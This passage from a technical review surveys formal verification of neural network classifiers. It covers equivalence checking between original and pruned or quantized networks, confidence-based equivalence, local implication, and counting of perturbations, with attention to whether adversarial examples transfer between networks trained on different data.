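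### Proving top-1 equivalence in the worst case

In the same paper, Teuber and colleagues prove that deciding whether two ReLU networks are top-1 equivalent over a polytope is coNP-complete. A polytope is a region bounded by linear inequalities, such as a box around an image. A problem is in coNP if every "no" answer has a short proof that a computer can check quickly. Here, a proof that the networks are not equivalent lists which side of zero each ReLU's input is on, and a few linear programs then confirm that the networks' top classes differ somewhere in the polytope.

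To show that the problem is as hard as any in coNP, they start from a question about a single network f: does any input strictly satisfy a given list of linear conditions on the input and on f's output? They first show that this question is NP-complete by encoding logic formulas in it, with ReLUs doing the work of "or". They then turn the question into a search for a disagreement between two networks:

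- The first network outputs f₁(x) + 1 and f₁(x) − 1, where f₁(x) is the first output of f. It always chooses class 1.
- The second network computes how far the input is from meeting each condition, with a negative number for a condition it meets. It takes the largest of these numbers, d, and outputs d and −d. It chooses class 2 exactly when d is negative, which means that the input meets every condition.

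The two networks therefore disagree on exactly the inputs that make the answer to the original question "yes". For example, suppose f is the unit u and the question is whether any picture makes u greater than 0.9. Then d = 0.9 − u. On the picture (1, 0), u is 1, so the first network outputs (2, 0), the second outputs (−0.1, 0.1), and they disagree. A fast method for checking top-1 equivalence would answer every such question quickly, and would also give a fast way to solve every other problem in NP.

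The conditions have to be strict because a top-1 violation requires one score to be strictly higher than another. The earlier proof for tolerance equivalence used conditions that allow equality, so it didn't directly apply to top-1 equivalence.

This result concerns the worst case and doesn't say how long a typical pair takes.

### Requiring agreement only where a network is confident

Tracking the difference between the networks helps with tolerance equivalence but not with top-1 equivalence. Of 1,199 local top-1 queries for pruned MNIST networks, VeryDiff proved 885 when it tracked the difference and 895 when it didn't. Tracking doesn't help because the reference network's lead is close to zero at the decision boundary, so even a tight bound on the difference can't rule out a change of label.

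To get around this, Teuber and colleagues propose a property that ignores inputs near the boundary. Let f₁ be the reference network, f₂ the new one, Y an input region and c a confidence threshold of at least ½. The inputs that count are

X(c) = {x in Y : softmaxᵢ(f₁(x)) ≥ c for some class i}.

The new network satisfies confidence-based equivalence if it is top-1 equivalent to the reference on X(c). Only the reference has to be confident, so the new network can choose the same class by any margin.

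Linear programs can't handle softmax, so VeryDiff uses a linear condition. If class i has a confidence of at least c, its raw score exceeds every other by at least

ln(c / (1 − c)).

At c = 0.9, this lead is about 2.2. The new network gives the same label if every raw score differs by less than 1.09 between the networks, because the lead is then more than twice the largest difference. A bound on the difference is now useful, since the label can change only if the networks differ substantially.

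The linear condition is exact for two classes, but with more classes it also admits some inputs on which the reference's confidence is below c. For five classes and c = 0.9, that confidence can be as low as 69%. A proof of equivalence remains valid because it covers all the required inputs as well as these extra ones, but the check may report a counterexample on which the reference's confidence is below c.

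The main test used small networks that sort particle collisions at CERN into five types. They had 16 inputs and either two hidden layers of 20, 40 or 80 units each or four hidden layers of 20 units each. Each of the 40 new networks was made by removing 10% to 50% of the original's hidden units and then training the smaller network for up to one pass through the data. The input regions were boxes reaching 0.1 to 3 standard deviations from the average input, and the thresholds ran from 0.5 to 0.9999999. This gave 1,600 queries, each limited to ten minutes.

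VeryDiff proved 77 of these, compared with 18 for α,β-CROWN. On the queries that both proved, its median speedup was about 325×. In one case it proved agreement at 90% confidence in 300 seconds, while the version that didn't track the difference ran out of time after covering 19% of the region.

However, 1,427 of the 1,600 queries had genuine counterexamples. Many of these failures are unsurprising, because pruning had reduced the accuracy of some networks from about 75% to below 40%. Most of the proofs that α,β-CROWN couldn't match held at lower confidence thresholds, but where the two tools reached the same threshold, it was 0.9999999, which excludes nearly all inputs that a network classifies with less than full confidence.

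Results were better for networks that distinguish two kinds of rice from seven measurements. VeryDiff proved 236 of 640 queries for copies that only had units removed, and 347 of 1,152 for copies that were then trained for five more epochs. The regions extended 0.5 to 3 standard deviations from the average. Confidence-based equivalence can thus be proved over much larger regions than a box around one image, but so far only for networks with few inputs and at most a few hundred units.

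### Copies and separately trained networks

None of these papers reports a test on two networks trained separately on different data. The table shows how each obtained its second network.

| Work | Second network |
|---|---|
| Kleine Büning and colleagues, 2020 | Compressed version of the first |
| Paulsen and colleagues, 2020 | The first with rounded weights |
| Teuber and colleagues, 2021 | Retrained version, or a student that imitates the first |
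| Eleftheriadis and colleagues, 2022 | Different architecture trained for the same task, same network after more training, or copy with altered weights |
| Teuber and colleagues, 2024 | The first with units or weights removed, often retrained |

Eleftheriadis and colleagues come closest. They compared networks trained for the same task with different architectures (one or two hidden layers), but they mention no difference in training data. Teuber and colleagues cite two more specialised tools, VeriPrune for pruned networks and QEBVerif for quantized ones.

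Kleine Büning and colleagues give different training data as one reason why two networks are unlikely to be exactly equivalent, even with the same number of layers and units. They therefore relax the equivalence property and shrink the input region, then apply the relaxed checks to compressed copies.

Differential verification needs a basis for pairing the units of two networks. When one network is a modified copy of the other, units can be paired by position, because pruning leaves the remaining units in place and retraining starts from their existing weights. Each unit in the copy therefore still computes something close to what its counterpart in the original computes. Where pruning has made a layer narrower, the tool can add units that always output zero to keep the rest aligned.

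Separately trained networks start from different random weights, and their seventeenth units have no particular connection. Suppose the unit that happens to be paired with u is

v = max(0, x₂ − x₁).

The difference before the ReLUs is now 2(x₁ − x₂), which lies between −2 and 2. Carrying that range through the ReLUs gives a bound twice as wide as the true range, which is −1 to 1. Subtracting separate bounds for the two networks gives the true range. The term (W₁ − W₂)y also makes the bounds too wide in later layers, because the weight differences are about as large as the weights themselves.

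Reordering the units would fix this for a shuffled copy. It may not help with separately trained networks, because a unit in one may have no counterpart in the other. For the rice networks, tracking the difference between a copy and its original typically made proofs over 100 times faster when the total difference between their weight matrices was below 20, but helped much less once that total exceeded 100.

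MILPEquiv, NNEquiv and the SMT encoding don't pair units, so they apply equally well to networks with unrelated weights or different architectures. However, network size limits them, and most such pairs will not be equivalent. The exception is an input box where separate bounds prove that both networks keep the correct label, but such a box contains no adversarial examples to transfer.

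## Proving transfer directly and treating the training data as a variable

An equivalence check looks for any input on which two networks disagree, and separately trained networks nearly always have one. The same solvers can answer questions about transfer. Both networks still receive the same perturbed image, but the constraints specify which of them must be wrong on it instead of whether their outputs match.

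### Constraints on errors

Suppose F and G both label an image x correctly as ℓ, and the solver may choose any permitted perturbation τ of size at most ε. Let e(F) be the highest score that F gives to any wrong class on x + τ, minus its score for ℓ on the same input. Ties aside, F misclassifies x + τ exactly when e(F) is positive. e(G) is the same quantity for G.

| Search for a τ with | If the solver finds one | If none exists |
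|---|---|---|
| e(F) > 0 and e(G) > 0 | Some adversarial example fools both networks | None does |
| e(F) > 0 and e(G) < 0 | An adversarial example of F fails to transfer to G | All of F's adversarial examples transfer to G |
| e(F) > 0 | F has an adversarial example | F is robust, so "all transfer" is vacuous |

For example, let F and G be the edge detectors with constants 0.05 and 0.08. Within radius 0.03 of the picture (0.6, 0.5), the brightness difference d ranges from 0.04 to 0.16. For F to be wrong and G right, d would have to be both at most 0.05 and above 0.08. The solver finds no such d, which proves that all of F's adversarial examples within this radius transfer to G.

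For two BNNs, only the last part of the equivalence formula changes. The condition o₁ ≠ o₂ becomes (o₁ ≠ ℓ) ∧ (o₂ ≠ ℓ) to look for a shared error, or (o₁ ≠ ℓ) ∧ (o₂ = ℓ) to look for a failure to transfer.

For ReLU networks, a mixed integer program can describe each unit exactly as before. "F is wrong" means that at least one wrong class beats ℓ, so the program needs a way to express "or". With ten digits, it can use nine variables aⱼ, one for each wrong class. Each must be 0 or 1, and they must sum to 1. If s is F's score for ℓ, the constraints are

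Fⱼ − s ≥ κ − M·(1 − aⱼ) for every wrong class j.

M is large enough that the constraint has no effect when aⱼ = 0. As in MILPEquiv, a small positive number κ replaces the strict inequality, so a proof doesn't cover leads smaller than κ. Encoding "G is right" doesn't require the aⱼ variables, because ℓ must score higher than every other class.

These additions are small compared with the ReLUs of the two networks, which still account for most of the computation. In the worst case, searching for a shared error is at least as hard as checking the robustness of one network, because the two problems are the same when G is wrong on every perturbed image.

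One advantage of the search over an equivalence check is that it can tolerate some error in the bounds. Approximate bounds can rarely prove top-1 equivalence, because any error in them matters at the decision boundary. They can sometimes still prove that no perturbation fools both networks. In the earlier example of a single pixel with brightness 0.50, one network errs below 0.47 and the other above 0.53, so a verifier that misplaces each boundary by 0.02 can still prove that the networks share no error. A proof of full transfer can tolerate similar errors only if G begins to err well before F does.

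Cui, Bertalan and colleagues (2023) relax equivalence in another way in *Certified Invertibility in Neural Networks via Mixed-Integer Programming*. They observe that two networks trained for the same task are practically never identical, so they ask whether one network's output determines the other's. Their program looks for two inputs that produce the same output in the first network but outputs as far apart as possible in the second. If the largest distance is zero, the second network's output is a function of the first's.

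This property doesn't imply transfer. The two edge detectors compute the same "edge" score, and each has a constant "no edge" score, so each one's scores determine the other's. But the picture (0.58, 0.52) fools only the detector whose constant is 0.08. The program is also larger, because it runs both networks on two inputs each.

### When one network is right whenever the other is

Baninajjar, Rezine and Aminifar (2025), in *Formal Local Implication Between Two Neural Networks*, define a property that amounts to full transfer. On a region D around a known input, network G implies network F if F is right on every input in D on which G is right. They use it to study how reliable a compressed network's decisions are compared with the original's, for example when the compressed network detects epileptic seizures on a wearable device.

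If F gets an input in D wrong, G does too, because F is right on every input in D where G is right. All of F's adversarial examples in D therefore transfer to G, which is the opposite direction to the implication from G to F. Baninajjar and colleagues don't draw this conclusion, and their paper doesn't discuss transfer.

Their method proves something stronger than implication. Write F(ℓ) and G(ℓ) for the two networks' scores for the true class, before softmax. For every wrong class j, they look for the smallest value in D of

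(F(ℓ) − Fⱼ) − (G(ℓ) − Gⱼ).

If this is never negative, F's score margin for the true class ℓ over class j is always at least as large as G's. So if F scores j above ℓ, G must too. The networks may still give different wrong labels, because G may score a third class above j.

For the edge detectors, F's lead for "edge" is d − 0.05 and G's is d − 0.08. The difference is always 0.03, so the method can prove that G implies F. This proof is informative at radius 0.03, where F has adversarial examples.

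The stronger condition depends on the scale of the scores. Halving both of F's scores changes none of its labels, but its lead becomes 0.5d − 0.025. At d = 0.16, this is 0.055, while G's lead is 0.08, so the condition fails even though G still implies F. In a footnote, Baninajjar and colleagues avoid this problem by minimising F's lead alone, with the constraint that G's lead is positive. This is the search for a perturbation that fools F but not G.

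The method replaces each ReLU whose input could be positive or negative with three linear inequalities, so that a linear program can handle the problem. These inequalities also allow some impossible outputs, so a failed proof is inconclusive. The method compares only the networks' final scores, so it can handle two different architectures without pairing up their hidden units.

The tests used the first 100 test images each of MNIST and CIFAR-10, plus recordings of brain activity and heartbeats, and included only inputs that the networks classified correctly. Most pairs consisted of an original network and a compact version of it, which came from one of these methods:

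- Pruning removed 10% to 90% of the weights on the image tasks.
- Quantization stored the weights with 4 to 16 bits.
- Distillation trained a network with a single layer of 20 units to imitate the original.
- A fourth method adjusted the weights to make the network easier to verify.

On MNIST, comparing the original network of seven 200-unit layers with a pruned or quantized copy took about 15 seconds per image at a radius of 0.001. The researchers proved more often that the quantized copy implied the original than the reverse. Near the images where they proved that the quantized copy implied the original, any adversarial example for the original also fools the quantized copy.

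A separate test compared three networks that were not compressed copies of one another. One was trained normally, and the other two were trained on adversarial examples of radius 0.1 and 0.3. The table restates the results as transfer at a radius of 0.001.

| Source | Target | Images with a proof |
|---|---|---|
| Trained at 0.1 | Ordinary | 57% |
| Trained at 0.3 | Ordinary | 57% |
| Trained at 0.3 | Trained at 0.1 | 42% |
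| Trained at 0.1 | Trained at 0.3 | 20% |
| Ordinary | Trained at 0.3 | 1% |
| Ordinary | Trained at 0.1 | 0% |

A standard verifier certified all three networks as robust on 100% of the images at this radius, so there were no adversarial examples to transfer, and these percentages don't measure shared weaknesses. Each network was right everywhere in each region, which means that implication held on every image in both directions. The percentages range from 0% to 57% only because the method also requires the source to have the larger lead.

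An informative test would need a radius at which the source makes mistakes. At a radius of 0.04, the share of images with a robustness certificate fell to 17% for the ordinary network, 29% for the one trained at 0.1 and 87% for the one trained at 0.3. Baninajjar and colleagues report no implication results for these networks at that radius.

Their results also suggest that separately trained networks would be harder to compare than compressed copies. They measured how much the range of possible differences narrowed when the program ran both networks on the same input instead of bounding each network separately. The table gives the reduction at a radius of 0.01.

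| Compact network | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Quantized | 87.2% | 75.2% |
| Pruned | 84.2% | 74.4% |
| Adjusted for verification | 57.3% | 30.9% |
| Distilled | 30.9% | 7.0% |

Distilled networks gained the least. They have a different architecture from the original network, so their hidden units don't correspond to the original's. Separately trained networks also lack this correspondence, so they would probably gain similarly little.

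### Counting the perturbations that fool both networks

A single perturbation that fools F but not G disproves full transfer, even if a million others fool both. Counting gives a more informative answer:

transfer share = (number of perturbations that fool both F and G) / (number that fool F).

This weights every perturbation equally, whereas a measured transfer rate depends on which ones an attack tends to find.

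Baluta, Shen and colleagues (2019), in *Quantitative Verification of Neural Networks And its Security Applications*, developed a method for counting the inputs that satisfy a given property. Their tool, NPAQ, works on BNNs in three steps:

1. It translates the network and the property into clauses for a SAT solver. The translation adds extra variables, and several settings of these can belong to the same image. The tool therefore counts only distinct settings of the input variables.
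2. It uses random constraints to split the solutions into many small groups of roughly equal size.
3. A SAT solver lists every solution in one group, and the tool multiplies that number by the number of groups.

With the default settings, the estimate is guaranteed to be within a factor of 1.8 of the true count with probability at least 80%. A transfer share is calculated from two counts, and the probability that both are within their limits could be as low as 60%. Even when they are, the share could be off by a factor of up to 1.8², or 3.24, so an estimated share of 0.20 could mean a true share anywhere from about 0.06 to 0.65. Tightening each count to a factor of 1.1 would narrow the range to 0.17–0.24, but the tighter setting took about 16 times as long in three test cases.

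Their definition covers a set of networks, and their first illustration counts the inputs on which two networks disagree. Counting the inputs that both networks get wrong would instead give the numerator of the transfer share. However, their experiments compare networks only by counting each one's errors separately.

Counting each network's errors separately doesn't determine how many transfer. The experiments used digits reduced to 10 × 10 black or white pixels, so 5,051 images lie within two pixel flips of any given digit. Two of the networks mislabelled 561 and 789 of these images on average. If two networks had those counts on one digit, they could share anywhere from 0 to 561 errors, so the transfer share from the first to the second could range from 0 to 1.

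NPAQ finished 97.1% of its 1,056 counts within 24 hours each, on networks with 6,280 to 51,410 parameters. Most of the failures were robustness counts. For the largest architecture, 17 of 30 counts ran out of time when exactly five pixels could flip. A count over two such networks would probably fail more often, because the formula would have to describe both.

A computer could settle these particular cases more simply by testing both networks on all of the roughly 75 million ways to flip five of 100 pixels. Random sampling would be faster still. If 22% of the perturbations fool the source, as they did on average for the network with a single internal layer of 100 units, then 10,000 random ones give about 2,200 errors, enough to estimate the transfer share to within about two percentage points. Baluta and colleagues argue for counting because sampling is unreliable when the event is rare.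 If one perturbation in a billion fools the source, 10,000 samples will almost certainly contain none that do.

### Leaving out one training example

Every method so far starts with two trained networks. Ideally, a claim about networks trained on different data should cover every network that some range of training sets could produce. Reshef, Kabaha and colleagues (2023), in *Verification of Neural Networks' Local Differential Classification Privacy*, do this for training sets that differ by one example. Their motive is privacy. If leaving a person's record out of the training set changes the label the network gives an input, an attacker might use that label to learn about the person.

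Their property concerns a region around an input and a label y. The network trained on the full dataset must give the label y throughout the region, and so must every network that the same procedure would produce with any single example left out. A dataset of 10,000 records gives 10,001 networks. Training and verifying all of them would take far too long, so their system, Sphynx, trains only some:

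1. It leaves out a few randomly chosen examples, one at a time, and trains a network for each.
2. For every weight and constant, it uses the observed values to predict an interval that should also contain the values in the networks it hasn't trained.
3. It trains more networks until the intervals almost stop changing.
4. It checks, with a mixed integer program, that every network whose weights lie in the intervals gives the label y throughout the region.

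For the edge detector, the proof works only if the intervals are narrow enough. Suppose the detector's weights can differ from 1 and −1 by up to 0.005, and its constant lies between 0.048 and 0.052. Within 0.02 of (0.6, 0.5), the lowest possible "edge" score is 0.995 × 0.58 − 1.005 × 0.52, or about 0.0545. This is above 0.052, so every such detector finds the edge. If the weights can differ by up to 0.01, the lowest score falls to 0.049 and the proof fails. The failure may be a false alarm, since perhaps no real training run produces that combination of weights.

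Reshef and colleagues tested Sphynx with binary classifiers on three tables of personal and financial records. Sphynx trained only 7% of the networks and reached 93% verification accuracy, and its analysis was about 17,000 times faster than checking every network.

The guarantee is weaker than the property. The intervals contain the weights of any one unseen network with a probability of at least 0.9, provided that the sampled networks are representative and the weights fit the assumed kind of distribution. With 10,000 possible omissions, about 1,000 networks could still have weights outside the intervals.

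If y is the true label, a proof means that none of the covered networks has an adversarial example in the region, so it gives no information about shared errors. But the definition doesn't require y to be correct, so the check could also prove that an adversarial example transfers across a set of training sets. Reshef and colleagues don't consider this use. One would first run the check on a single point, an adversarial example x + τ of the full network, with its wrong label, and then on the original x with the correct label. If both checks succeed, x + τ is an adversarial example for every network that the intervals cover. This would only prove transfer across training sets that are almost identical.

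### Larger changes to the training data

The number of training sets grows very quickly once more examples can change. A dataset of 10,000 examples has about 50 million subsets with two examples left out. There are roughly 10 to the power 18,059 ways to choose half of the MNIST training images. The weights would also vary much more, and intervals that covered all of them would be too wide to prove anything.

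Differential privacy has a similar limit. *Guarding the Privacy of Label-Only Access to Neural Network Classifiers via iDP Verification* (2025) gives the standard definition, which applies to procedures that add random noise. If two datasets differ in one example, the probability of any outcome on one is at most eᵖ times its probability on the other, where p measures the loss of privacy. Suppose p = 0.1 and a network trained on one dataset mislabels a particular perturbed image with probability 0.9. A network trained on the other then mislabels it with probability at least 0.81, which is a form of guaranteed transfer. But each further change to the dataset multiplies the factor by eᵖ again. Turning one half of MNIST into the other takes 30,000 replacements, so the factor becomes e³⁰⁰⁰, which is too large for the guarantee to be useful.

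Research on data poisoning, in which an attacker alters some of the training examples, considers more changes to the training set. One defence, deep partition aggregation, divides the training set into disjoint parts, trains a network on each and predicts the label with the most votes. An altered example affects only one part, so it can change at most one vote. If 70 of 100 networks choose one label and 30 choose another, an attacker must alter at least 20 examples to change the winner.

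This certificate can also show that an adversarial example transfers. If 70 of the 100 networks give a perturbed image the same wrong label, the vote stays wrong after any 19 changes to the training set. If the vote on the original image is correct by the same margin, the adversarial example transfers to the voting system trained on any such altered set. The example may not transfer between every pair of individual networks, because the other 30 disagree with the majority.

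A more direct approach would bound the weights through every step of training. With a learning rate of 0.1, batches of 100 images and gradients limited to between −1 and 1, replacing one image in a batch changes a weight by at most 0.002 at that step. Replacing the whole batch can change it by 0.2. The changed weights alter later gradients, so the bounds keep widening over thousands of steps. Reshef and colleagues considered bounding the relations between weights in this way but judged that the error would be too large for the bounds to be useful. The poisoning verifiers they cite cover either decision trees or image classifiers under patch attacks, and the researchers found that neither applied to their problem.

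### Proofs about networks trained on disjoint data

None of the verification papers discussed here, including those from 2025 and 2026, proves either full transfer or the absence of shared errors for two networks trained on disjoint data. Experiments have settled the simpler questions for particular networks and images. Many adversarial examples fooled both of the MNIST networks trained on separate halves of the data, and many others fooled only the source network.

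Existing tools can also prove that two networks share no errors near some images. They only need to certify that one of the two networks is robust there, regardless of what data the other was trained on.

An image remains unsettled when each network has adversarial examples on it but no attack finds one that fools both. Only a joint search can show that no shared example exists. This search looks feasible for small networks and small radii, since it has the same structure as local equivalence checks that already work on pairs of networks with a few hundred units. At larger radii, more ReLUs are undecided and the search would take much longer.

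A proof would apply only to the two networks in the formula. To learn about the effect of the training data, researchers could draw many pairs of training sets from the same source, train a pair of networks on each and run the same check on every pair. If the solver found a shared error near a given image for all 20 of 20 independent pairs, they could conclude with 95% confidence that at least 86% of pairs produced this way share an error there.
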